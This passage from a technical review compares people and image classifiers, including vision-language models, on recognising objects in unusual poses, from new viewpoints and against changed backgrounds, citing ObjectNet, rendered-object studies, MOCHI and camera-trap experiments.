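This was enough for the 2019 argument, because the networks were so far behind that even a true human figure of 85% would hardly have mattered. The result is also good evidence that most of the photographs contain enough information to identify the object. Later experiments are consistent with it. In the Plymouth study, people with unlimited time correctly named 94% of objects in full ObjectNet photographs, though the researchers had first removed the images that were hard to agree on.

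The 95% human score is much less useful for judging a classifier that scores close to 90%. Its margin of error would be about 4 points either way if it came from 100 answers, and about 1.4 points if it came from 1,000. People also had a different task from the classifier. Someone who is asked what is present can answer "a mug, a plate and a sponge" and be right about the mug, while a classifier scored on top-1 accuracy has one guess at the object the worker meant. This probably raises the human score. But a person who doesn't know the list of labels may call a "pitcher" a "jug" and be marked wrong, depending on how the researchers counted such answers.

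95% is not a ceiling for classifiers either. The images that people consistently got wrong mostly showed unusual examples of an object, or views that hide its characteristic shape. *ObjectNet Dataset* also lists dim light as a cause. Some of these photographs may be impossible to identify with confidence, while others may be recognisable to someone who knows more varieties of the object, such as more kinds of French press. An average over seven people can't separate these two cases, and it doesn't identify the photographs that nearly everyone recognises, which a classifier should also get right.

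### What ObjectNet leaves out

Every object is something a person can pick up and turn over indoors. None is very large, very small, dangerous or fixed to a wall, and there are no live animals or cars. Workers also couldn't damage the objects, which rules out images of smashed mugs, for example.

The photographs are easy in other ways, and Barbu and colleagues intended this. The object is usually in the centre with nothing in front of it, and many of the backgrounds are fairly tidy. Workers were told which room to use, but not where in the room to put the object or how much clutter to include, so clutter varies but isn't controlled. A typical picture shows a mug on its side on a bathroom floor rather than half-buried under plates in a sink. Barbu and colleagues planned to add controls for clutter, lighting and hidden objects in later versions.

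Some links between objects and their surroundings also remain. People hold certain objects more often than others while photographing them, and some kinds of object tend to have particular colours. Rotation is the least reliable of the three conditions, since an object that won't stay upside down will appear that way less often than the program specified.

### From 29% to 88%

In 2019, Barbu and colleagues wrote that the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet showed no sign of closing. Newer networks did better on both, but none since AlexNet had improved by a large amount. Barbu's team expected the benefit of more data to level off eventually, and suggested that the next big gain might come from networks designed to handle viewpoint, rotation and background directly. Their description was fair for six networks trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, but it stopped being true within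 two years.

The scores below come from two papers by developers of image-text encoders, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) and *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, Meta, 2025). All the models except ResNet-152 are zero-shot.

| Model | Year | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ObjectNet, 113 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet | Tested in 2019 | Not comparable | 29% |
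| CLIP (large version) | 2021 | 75.5% | 69.9% |
| CoCa | 2022 | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| LiT-22B | 2023 | 85.9% | 87.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 2025 | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder (largest version) | 2025 | 85.4% | 88.2% |

The last three models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the ImageNet score covers 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, while the ObjectNet score covers 113 kinds of household object. The higher scores therefore don't mean that odd poses are easier to classify. Barbu and colleagues compared the same classes in both datasets. The rise in the last column is still large, and most of it came between 2019 and 2022.

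Image encoders have improved on ObjectNet without any special design for viewpoint or background. Tschannen and colleagues list several encoders that use the same small vision transformer, patch size and image size but differ in training data and methods. Of these, CLIP scores 55.3% on ObjectNet, the first SigLIP 70.7% and SigLIP 2 73.6%. SigLIP 2 was trained on a collection of 10 billion web images. Model size also matters, and the largest SigLIP 2 scores about 14 points higher than this small one.

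Training methods can also help when the data stay the same. Bolya and colleagues kept a set of 2.3 billion image-text pairs fixed and changed the training procedure one step at a time. Heavily cropping the training images at random, varying their brightness and colour, and flipping some left to right raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. Raising the image resolution near the end of training added 0.5 points on ImageNet but 1.4 on an average of six test sets that included ObjectNet. For the final model they added 22 million captioned videos, and its ObjectNet score rose from 87.1% to 88.2%. This may be because videos often show an object from changing angles, but Bolya and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

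### The remaining distance to people

The Perception Encoder's accuracy of 88.2% is about 7 points below the human figure of 95%. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* reports 18,574 ObjectNet images in the shared classes. On that many images, the Perception Encoder would make about 2,200 mistakes and a person would make about 930.

Testing on the usual 113 classes also overstates how well the models recognise objects. Bolya and colleagues note that it rewards a model for knowing ImageNet's classes, so they tested on the full set of 313 as well. The Perception Encoder fell to 79.0%, which widened its gap to the human figure to 16 points, and SigLIP 2 fell to 78.1%. InternVL-C, an older encoder, fell further, from 80.6% to 67.2%. Some of the extra errors probably have little to do with unusual poses, because the longer list has separate entries for mugs, drinking cups and plastic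 cups, and for notebooks and notepads. People choosing from the same 313 names would confuse some of these too.

A third result comes from a set-up closer to that of 2019, when the networks had learned their classes from ImageNet. *DINOv3* (2025), from Meta, kept several encoders unchanged and trained a new last layer for each on ImageNet's labelled images. Its scores and the zero-shot scores together show a surprising pattern.

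| Encoder | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, trained last layer | ObjectNet, zero-shot | ObjectNet, trained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 85.4% | 89.3% | 88.2% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 78.6% |

Learning from ImageNet's labels raised accuracy on ImageNet by about 4 points, but ObjectNet accuracy was 8 to 9 points lower. One likely reason is that the new layer learned to recognise objects partly by their surroundings in ImageNet's photographs, such as the table under a mug. The answer lists may also explain part of the difference, because a layer trained on ImageNet has 1,000 outputs, while a zero-shot model can choose from only the 113 relevant names, which is easier. With a trained last layer, the best encoder is about 15 points behind the human figure.

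DINOv3 scored 79.0% on this test, compared with 66.4% for its predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv3's encoder learned from images without captions or labels, so captions are not essential for handling ObjectNet's poses and rooms, even though the first big improvement came from a model that used them.

The mistakes classifiers still make on these images would matter less if their wrong answers had low scores. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tested this on 16,825 ObjectNet images with five conventional classifiers. Its simplest method uses the share given to the top label as a measure of confidence. When one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher share 79 to 82% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% by chance. A low share is therefore a useful warning, but many wrong answers have higher shares than right ones.

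### Large vision-language models

The developers of the strongest general models of 2026, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, appear not to have published ObjectNet scores, so the gap between these models and the human score is unknown. The closest results from 2026 come from two different kinds of test on smaller models.

In the first kind, researchers adapt a large vision-language model to match images with labels through vectors, as CLIP does. *MoEMB* (September 2026) lists ObjectNet scores for several such models on the MMEB-V2 benchmark. Embed-RL-4B scores highest, at 75.4%, and the larger of the paper's own two models scores 73.7%. The highest score in *See the Answer, Learn to Embed* (November 2026) is 74.1%.

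These scores are lower than 88%, but the tests aren't equivalent. *Adaptive Global and Fine-Grained Perceptual Fusion for MLLM Embeddings* (2026) lists CLIP's scores on the earlier version of this benchmark as only 43.4% on ObjectNet and 55.8% on ImageNet, far below the large CLIP model's scores in the usual tests. The difference between 75.4 and 95 is therefore a poor measure of how far these models are from people.

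Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. Embed-RL-4B and UME-R1-7B score almost the same on its ImageNet task, at 79.5% and 80.4%. On ObjectNet, UME-R1-7B scores 42.3%, 33 points lower than Embed-RL-4B. Even a model built on a large vision-language model can evidently still do well on ImageNet and score nearly 40 points lower on ObjectNet, much as the networks of 2019 did.

In the second kind of test, the model names the object without choosing from a list. *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (2026) tested small models this way and presented HyMOR, which combines a vision-language model with a specialist encoder for animals and plants. Wizwand's leaderboard *General Object Recognition on ObjectNet 313 (test)* lists scores for HyMOR and other models on all 313 classes. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, gets 22.7% if its answer must match the label exactly and 45.6%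 if another language model judges the answer. HyMOR's best version does only slightly better, at 24.4% and 46.9%.

Changing the marking rule can double Gemma's score, a bigger difference than any between the leading encoders. In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options also affect the score. Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet fell by 10 to 15% when the wrong options were names that classifiers often confuse with the right one, instead of random names.

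## Changes of viewpoint and pose

ObjectNet varied each object's rotation along with the room and the camera angle, so its scores can't show how much pose alone lowers accuracy. Other experiments isolate pose by using computer-rendered objects, which researchers can turn to any angle without changing the rest of the picture.

### Turning the picture and turning the object

A photograph of a mug turned on its side contains everything that the upright photograph does. Turning the picture by an angle θ moves the point at (x, y) to

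x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ, y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

When a picture is rotated, a program can calculate each point's new position from its old one, and rotating the picture back restores the original, except for any corners that fell outside the frame.

Turning the mug itself is another matter. Suppose it stands upright and turns about its vertical axis, and let z be how far a point lies in front of that axis, towards the camera. Ignoring perspective, the point moves to

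x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ, y′ = y

The photograph records horizontal and vertical position but not depth, so it doesn't contain enough information to calculate the new view. A life-size picture of a mug, glued to cardboard, looks the same from the front as the mug itself. After a quarter turn, the cardboard looks like a thin line, while the mug still looks like a mug.

Turning an object also hides parts of it. Suppose a mug's handle sticks out 6 cm to the right (x = 6, z = 0) and a printed logo faces the camera (x = 0, z = 4). A quarter turn puts the logo at x = 4, on the edge of the mug, and the handle at x = 0, behind the mug. The handle no longer shows in the outline, and the camera now faces a surface that was hidden before. No rearrangement of the first photograph's pixels could produce the second. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models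 for Robust Perception*, call such changes non-invertible and note that mathematical guarantees for handling picture rotations don't extend to them.

Developers can train a network on sideways pictures by rotating their existing photographs in software, but to train it on the back of a mug they need another photograph or a 3D model.

### Early tests with rendered objects

In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D objects in strange poses and found that two standard convolutional networks misclassified most of them. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, extended the test to 38 newer networks. They produced 27,540 images by rendering 17 objects, including a fire engine, a park bench and a forklift, at angles covering a full rotation.

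Every network did worse on rotated objects than on nearly upright ones, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. The drop depended little on the type of network, but it did depend on the amount of training data. A large version of Noisy Student, which had trained on 300 million extra images, had the smallest drop, but it still mistook a cannon for a harp and a tank for a shield at certain angles.

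Most networks did only slightly worse when the object was turned in depth than when it was turned in the plane of the picture. The difference was clearer for the best networks. Noisy Student, which was trained on pictures rotated in software, did well when Abbas and Deny rotated the whole image, but this training didn't fully prepare it for objects turned in depth. All the networks did worst at around 90 degrees.

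The effects of separate changes also seem to multiply. Abbas and Deny found that multiplying a network's accuracy on turned objects by its accuracy on shrunken ones predicted, for most networks, its accuracy on objects that were both. A network that correctly names 80% of turned objects and 90% of small ones would name about 72% of objects that are both. A mug in a real sink may be tilted, distant and partly covered at once, so testing one change at a time probably overstates how well a network would recognise it.

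The drop was much smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny also tested networks on frames from videos that people filmed while walking around household objects. On average, accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same categories, and four networks with very large training sets were almost equally accurate on both. People who film a chair this way mostly keep it upright, so these videos contain few of the views that lowered accuracy on the rendered images.

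### People and models on 147 rendered images

Abbas and Deny had no human scores, and judged by eye which mistakes a person would avoid. They and three other researchers then measured human recognition in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, January 2025).

Ollikka and colleagues chose 3D models of 51 kinds of object from ImageNet's classes, such as a backpack, a canoe and a frying pan. Each object had to have a clear upright position and look different from different angles. They rendered every object without a background, upright and in 180 random rotations, and ran the network Noisy Student on the images. For each object they kept the upright image, one rotated image that the network classified correctly and, if there was one, a rotated image that it misclassified. The network classified six objects correctly in all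 180 rotations, so the final set had 147 images, of which 51 were upright, 51 were rotated and classified correctly, and 45 were rotated and misclassified.

The 24 observers were Finnish students aged 19 to 54. Each saw 49 images, with no object shown in more than one pose. Half of them saw each image for 40 ms and half for 150 ms, followed by half a second of flickering coloured squares. The observer then picked one of two names. The wrong name was always either Noisy Student's mistaken answer or, when the model was right, one of its next highest-ranked labels. Afterwards the observers saw the same images again without a time limit.

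The same test was run on five networks without a language model, including a vision transformer and SWAG, a convolutional network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. Each network's answer was whichever of the two names it scored higher. For the image-text model SigLIP, the answer was the name it scored as the better match for the image. The large vision-language models received the image with a question offering the two names.

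| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG (best of the five) | 100% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
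| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Rotation made no measurable difference to people with unlimited viewing time, so these images meet the recognition condition almost perfectly. The vision networks lost about a third of their accuracy. That loss is larger than it looks, because guessing would score 50%. If a network could answer some of the questions and guessed the rest, a score of 67.1% would mean that it could answer only about 34% of them. The same five networks scored between 91% and 100% on rendered objects turned by no more than 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the images doesn't explain the loss.

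The large vision-language models also differed widely. Claude 3 Opus did worse than chance, perhaps partly because the researchers marked any answer other than the two names as wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 1.2 points below people, a difference of about one of the 96 rotated images. Rewording the question also changed the scores by a few points. On the images that Noisy Student had got wrong, it lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

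Ollikka and colleagues couldn't determine why Gemini did so well. It may be able to compare each name with the image, as a person can, or it may have trained on more pictures of rotated objects. The 3D models were also available online, so Gemini may have trained on images of the same objects. All the AI models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with the general models of 2026. A repeat would need harder images, since Gemini 1.5 Flash already scored close to the maximum on these.

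A model that can name rotated objects may still struggle with rotation in other tasks. *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested people and a Gemini model on problems that involve comparing simple geometric figures. Rotating the figures had no significant effect on people's performance. Gemini did almost as well as people when the figures were at 90 degrees, worse at other angles, and very badly when the figures were rotated randomly. Plain geometric figures offer little except their shape, without the recognisable texture and parts that a canoe keeps when it is rotated.

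### Images chosen by one network's mistakes

Almost half of the rotated images were chosen for the test because a neural network had failed on them. Different networks tend to fail on the same images, so choosing images this way could make networks in general look worse than they are. Ollikka and colleagues left Noisy Student out of the comparison for this reason, and scored the other networks separately on the two groups of rotated images.

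The five vision networks averaged 80.0% on the images that Noisy Student had named correctly and 54.2% on those it had got wrong. People with no time limit did about equally well on both groups, at close to 100%. The selection of images therefore exaggerated the gap between people and networks, but a gap of almost 20 points remains on the images that Noisy Student had recognised, where the best of the five networks reached only 82%.

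A rough calculation gives the size of the exaggeration. Ollikka and colleagues cite the earlier study to put Noisy Student's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If the two groups of images appeared in that proportion, the average for the five networks would be

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% = 76.3%

This is about 9 points higher than the published average but still more than 20 points below the human figure. The result is only approximate because the failure rate comes from a different set of objects.

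The check leaves one source of bias in place, because Noisy Student also supplied the wrong names, even for the images it had recognised. Similar networks may be more likely than people to choose those names.

Most of the vision-language models also had this weakness to some degree. Accuracy fell between the two groups of images by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18 for GPT-4o, but by only 4.7 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

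### Why people need more time

When people saw rotated objects for 40 ms, they were about as accurate as the vision networks. Ollikka and colleagues also measured error consistency, the degree to which two observers fail on the same images, and found that the networks' errors matched one another significantly more than they matched people's. This suggests that the first moments of human vision do not work like these networks.

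Some images suggest why. All the networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs resemble matches, while most people recognised it even when they saw it for only 40 ms. People often mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar shape and colour, but the networks labelled it correctly, possibly from the fine pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people who see an object only briefly rely on its overall structure, while networks rely on its details. They add that a proper test would have to change texture and structure independently.

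The images that people failed to recognise at 40 ms often showed a long object end-on, such as a corkscrew or a violin. In others, the object's rotation hid the part that identifies it, such as the face of a watch. Ollikka and colleagues discuss three ways more time might help.

- The brain may need time to gather evidence. Coarse and fine features reach the visual areas at different moments, and the signals are noisy, so a longer look gives a more reliable total.
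- Later visual areas may send signals back to earlier ones. Visual processing seems to run mostly in one direction for the first 80 ms or so, and the flickering squares that follow a brief image probably interrupt the feedback.
- The visual system may exchange signals with other parts of the brain, including those that direct the eyes. The viewer can then look at one part of the object after another and combine the results.

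The timing helps to separate these explanations. Accuracy rose by almost 19 points between 40 and 150 ms. The exchange with other brain areas is thought to begin later than that, so evidence-gathering or feedback within the visual system must account for much of the improvement. Eye movements could explain some of the further 10 points that people gained without a time limit, but the unlimited test differed in two other ways. People had already seen the images once, and the two names were on the screen from the start. The researchers expected the earlier glimpse to have a negligible effect, but knowing the possible answers while looking could well have helped.

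An older idea is that people rotate the object in their minds. In a 1971 experiment by Shepard and Metzler, people judged whether two pictures showed the same shape built from blocks, and their response times rose linearly with the angle between the two views. In 1985, Jolicoeur found a similar relationship when people named sketches of everyday objects. These times fit mental rotation but don't prove it, because larger rotations may be harder for any method. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) gives some support to this doubt. It tested whether the features inside vision networks could distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image, and found that the task became harder with more complex rotations and more hidden parts. Those networks pass every image through the same fixed series of layers, so they can't be rotating the object through the intermediate angles.

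Still, a program can use something like mental rotation to good effect. FoCal, which Singhal and colleagues built, takes one picture of an object and uses a generator called TRELLIS to construct a 3D version of it. It then renders this version from many directions, 30 degrees apart, and gives each rendering an "energy":

E = γ₁ E_CLIP + γ₂ E_diff

The first term is low when CLIP matches the image closely to a known category, and the second is low when the image generator Stable Diffusion scores the image as ordinary. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ weight the two terms. FoCal picks the rendering with the lowest energy, usually a typical view, and passes it to the classifier.

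Singhal and colleagues tested this on a large collection of 3D objects, using a version of CLIP adapted to images without backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst viewpoints rose from 12% to 62%. The 12% is low partly because the researchers ranked the viewpoints by how badly the classifier did on them. The 62% is more informative, because it shows that a classifier can often name an object from a bad view if another program first works out what the object would look like from a better one. The method is slow because each picture requires many renderings. TRELLIS also has to guess what the original view hides, and if it guesses wrongly, the classifier may receive a convincing picture of the wrong object.

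### Learning to recognise unseen views

FoCal leaves the classifier unchanged. *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) instead examines what training images a network needs to recognise an object from a side it has never been shown. The researchers arranged their images in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One dataset has five car models and five ranges of camera direction, making 25 combinations. They withheld five of these for testing, one in each row and column, and trained networks on different numbers of the remaining 20.

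The total number of training images stayed the same, so networks trained on more combinations had fewer images of each. They were much better at recognising the withheld combinations, but slightly worse on new images of familiar ones. The same pattern appeared with photographs of toy vehicles and with handwritten digits of different sizes and positions. Madan and colleagues also checked that the gain didn't come merely from the training views being closer to the withheld ones.

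These tests are easier than tests with a completely new viewpoint. The training images never show one particular car from the side, but they do show other cars from the side and that car from other angles. For household objects, the equivalent would be a classifier trained on images of bowls and pans from below, but of mugs only from above and from the front.

To explain the result, Madan and colleagues looked at individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. A neuron that helps to name a mug from any side should respond more to mugs than to other things, and about equally to all views of a mug. They measured the first property as selectivity and the second as invariance:

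S = (â − ā) / (â + ā), I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)

Here â is the neuron's average response to its preferred category, ā is its average response to the others, and the highest and lowest responses are those to different views of the preferred category. All responses run from 0 to 1. The specialisation score is √(S × I).

Suppose a neuron responds to four views of a mug with 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and to other objects with 0.2 on average. Its selectivity is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6, its invariance is 0.8, and its specialisation is about 0.69. A second neuron responds with 1.0 to an upright mug seen from the side, hardly at all to the other views, and with 0 to a mug seen from below. Its invariance is zero, so its specialisation is also zero, even if it separates upright mugs from bowls well.

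Neurons became more specialised as the networks were trained on more combinations, and accuracy on the withheld combinations rose with specialisation. The networks had to identify both the category and the viewpoint, and these tasks conflict because a neuron can't both ignore the viewpoint and encode it. Separate networks for the two tasks did far better on withheld combinations than one network that shared its layers between them. On familiar combinations, the shared network was as good or slightly better. Doubling the number of neurons in the shared network made little difference, which suggests that the problem was the conflict and not a lack of capacity. These results fit the account of specialised neurons, but the evidence is a correlation. Madan and colleagues didn't report changing the neurons directly to see whether accuracy changed as well.

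In *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, Luo and Müller (2025) ran a simpler version with 32 categories of 3D object. They trained four networks on 185,000 images each, varying only how far the camera could move around the object. The network trained on a single fixed view scored 99.3% on new images from that view and 15.6% on unseen views. Widening the range of camera positions raised accuracy on unseen views to 28.9% and then 62.2%. The fourth network, trained on views from every direction, scored 90.3% on the same images. Its training had covered these views, so its score shows the benefit of that coverage rather than an ability to generalise to new views.

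Luo and Müller also report that training on diverse views makes networks more robust to damaged images, but the result depends on which views are tested. Under mild damage, the network trained on all views scored 34.4% on views that the other networks had not seen in training, while the fixed-view network scored 7.6%. On images from each network's own familiar views, the fixed-view network did better, scoring 62.7% against 37.1%.

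More variety in training may not help with every kind of rotation. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell apart 50 individual aeroplanes, cars or shapes built from blocks. The networks saw between 10 and 40 of the objects in every orientation and the rest only within a narrow range of orientations. The researchers tested the networks on the objects with restricted views, using all the orientations that training had left out.

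Accuracy on those orientations rose as the networks saw more objects from every direction, again with the number of images fixed. But the networks succeeded mainly on three kinds of new orientation. Some were small turns away from a familiar one. Others had a similar silhouette, such as an aeroplane from behind when training had shown it from the front. The third kind, which accounted for most of the improvement, looked like a familiar view turned in the plane of the picture. To measure how close a turn comes to this, Cooper and colleagues used

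E = |c · e|

where c is the direction in which the camera points and e is the axis of the turn, both with length one. E is 1 when the object turns like the hand of a clock facing the camera, and 0 when it turns about an axis at right angles to the camera's direction, as the mug did in the earlier example. A formula built from the three rules predicted the pattern of successes and failures closely, with a correlation above 0.8 in every condition. For other turns in depth, accuracy stayed low.

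This result is less encouraging than that of Madan and colleagues, although both studies trained networks on some objects shown from every side. One likely reason is that Madan's networks were trained on views of the withheld car from up to four of the five directions, while Cooper's were trained on only a narrow range of views of each test object. Telling 50 aeroplanes apart also requires finer distinctions than telling an aeroplane from a car. Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and in networks pretrained on ImageNet. They didn't test models trained on web-scale data.

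Newer encoders still lose accuracy as the view changes. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) gave encoders reference views of an object and measured how well their features could mark out the same object's pixels in other views. Performance typically fell as the camera moved away from the reference views. DINOv3 and CLIP were among the most robust. SigLIP 2 deteriorated sharply at extreme angles even though it is one of the best encoders on ObjectNet, so an encoder can evidently name objects well without its features for each part of an object staying the same as the object turns.

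### Matching shapes across views

Some tests don't involve naming objects, only judging whether two views show the same one. The largest is MOCHI, which Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*. In most trials, the viewer sees three pictures together, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and has to pick out the different object. The objects include chairs, cars and lamps, as well as invented shapes with no names.

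More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials on over 2,000 sets of pictures. The scores are normalised, so that 0 means guessing and 100% means no errors. With three pictures to choose from, the conversion is

normalised accuracy = (accuracy − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

People scored 78%, which corresponds to choosing correctly in about 85% of such trials. The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%, even though the researchers had trained a small classifier on its features for this task. The largest DINOv2 has thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest version tested, but scored only about 11 points higher.

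People took longer on the trials where DINOv2 did badly, and still got many of them right. Bonnen and colleagues also tracked people's eyes on some of the pictures. Different people looked at much the same parts of an object, but the parts that DINOv2 gave weight to matched theirs no better than chance. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people do about as well as vision models on such tasks when they see the pictures for under 100 ms. The same is true of people with damage to the brain areas that combine successive glances. Both findings fit the idea that extra time helps partly because people can look at several places and combine what they see.

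In February 2026, a model reached the human level on this benchmark. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a transformer trained on sets of pictures taken from different places in the same scene. It learned to estimate where each camera had stood, how far away everything was, and how reliable those distances were. The reliability estimate tends to be high where two pictures show the same surface.

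The researchers used these estimates to pick the odd one out of three pictures without any further training. They gave VGGT the pictures two at a time and averaged its confidence for each pair. They then chose the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence.

| Viewer | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% |
| People | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 (large version) | 28.5% |

The difference between VGGT and people is not statistically significant. DINOv2's large version scored 40% in the 2024 study, with the help of a trained classifier. VGGT takes that model's features as input, so its later layers must have added most of what the task requires. It is less certain that training on many views made the difference. VGGT also learned from measured distances, and it compares two pictures directly, whereas DINOv2 processes each one separately. Three other models trained on multiple views did not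 reach the human level.

The same trials were hard for VGGT and for people. People were 63.0% accurate on trials where VGGT's confidence differed least between the pictures, and 92.5% accurate where it differed most. They took about 4.2 seconds on trials that VGGT solved only in its later layers, compared with 3.2 seconds on those it solved earliest. These relationships are strong when the researchers average over groups of trials. For single trials, the correlation between layers and response times is weak (0.16) after they allow for VGGT's confidence. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa caution that people and the model may share difficulties without solving the task in the same way, since VGGT has no eye movements and passes through its layers only once.

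Matching shapes is a different task from naming objects. In MOCHI, both views of the object are on the screen, so the viewer can compare them part by part without knowing what the object is. A classifier naming a mug seen from below has only that one picture and must connect it with what it learned from other mugs.

The two tasks sometimes require opposite answers. Many of MOCHI's trials show two different chairs, which the viewer must tell apart, while a classifier must label both "chair". VGGT outputs distances and camera positions, not labels, and Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa didn't test whether its features help with naming. A model can also be much better at naming objects than at matching them. With a last layer trained on ImageNet, DINOv2 labels about two thirds of ObjectNet's objects correctly, but its features alone are a poor guide to which two of three pictures show the same chair.

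## Changes of scene setting and clutter

Unlike turning a mug, moving it to a flower bed or stacking plates beside it can leave every pixel of the mug unchanged, yet a classifier may still label the image differently. A new setting removes a cue that the classifier has learned to use, or replaces it with a misleading one. Clutter adds objects that the classifier may label instead of the mug, or that hide part of it.

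### How a classifier learns to use the background

In Arjovsky's thought experiment, a network recognises cows by their green pastures and then fails to recognise cows on a beach. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because any pattern that lowers the error on the training images is useful, whether it is in the cow or in the field.

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each, and its last layer receives only two features. The outline feature s is +1 when the animal looks like a cow and −1 when it looks like a camel. It is right for 90% of the training images, because outlines vary with the angle. The ground feature g is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it matches the animal in 95% of images. If the two features make unrelated mistakes, the weights that best fit the training images are

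z = ln(0.90 / 0.10) × s + ln(0.95 / 0.05) × g = 2.20 s + 2.94 g

and the share for "cow" is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Training reaches such weights in small steps. Both start at zero, so every image gets a share of 50%. Each step then changes a weight in proportion to the feature and the remaining error, and the weight for grass grows faster because grass matches the label more often. As the network gets most images right, the errors and the steps shrink. Only the rare cows on sand still lower the weight for grass, but they are too few to make much difference.

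A cow on grass with a clear outline now gets z = 5.14 (a share of 99%). The same cow on a beach gets z = −0.74 (32%), so the network classifies it as a camel. If the outline feature were right for 99% of images, its weight would be 4.60 and the cow on the beach would get 84%. A network can therefore become less dependent on the background by getting better at recognising shapes, even with the same training photographs.

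*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example from Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. Clarifai gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow in an Alpine pasture. For two pictures of cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", and for one of those pictures, none of the five was an animal.

### Animals at new camera locations

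Beery and colleagues used camera traps to measure the problem on more than a few chosen pictures. Biologists fix these cameras in place, and heat or movement triggers them, so no photographer picks the angle or waits for a good pose. Each camera's background hardly changes, so a network can easily learn to associate a place with the animals that visit it. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and 15 classes, such as bobcat and coyote.

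"Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on 13,553 camera-trap images from ten locations. It then tested the network on images taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations.

| What the network receives | Top-1 error, familiar locations | Top-1 error, new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
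| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, counting a burst of frames as correct if any frame is | 5.5% | 12.1% |

In every row, the error is more than twice as high at new locations as at familiar ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups of locations, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Cropping more than halves the error in both groups, which suggests that scenery and small animals cause many of the mistakes. But even with cropping, the error is still more than twice as high at new locations. Some scenery remains inside the crop, and the new locations also differ in lighting and type of camera.

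This experiment tests novelty better than it tests whether ordinary people could recognise the animals. Beery and colleagues say that darkness, blur, camouflage and bushes can make the animals hard to identify even for people. When biologists can't identify an animal in one frame, they look at the other frames in the burst. The label therefore doesn't show that anyone could identify the animal from the single image the network received, and Beery and colleagues don't report human accuracy for comparison.

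Researchers still use the images. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna to test how well models perform when the region changes. Nobody appears to have published scores on the original test for the strongest general models of 2026.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled the background directly. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test images each. A program then cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph, either from the same class (a bird on another bird's branch, for example) or from a random class.

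The comparison between these two sets is the most informative, because both contain the rough edges that cutting and pasting leaves behind. Xiao and colleagues call the difference in accuracy the background gap. The table gives the results for two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet's competition images and the other only on those in the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
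|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

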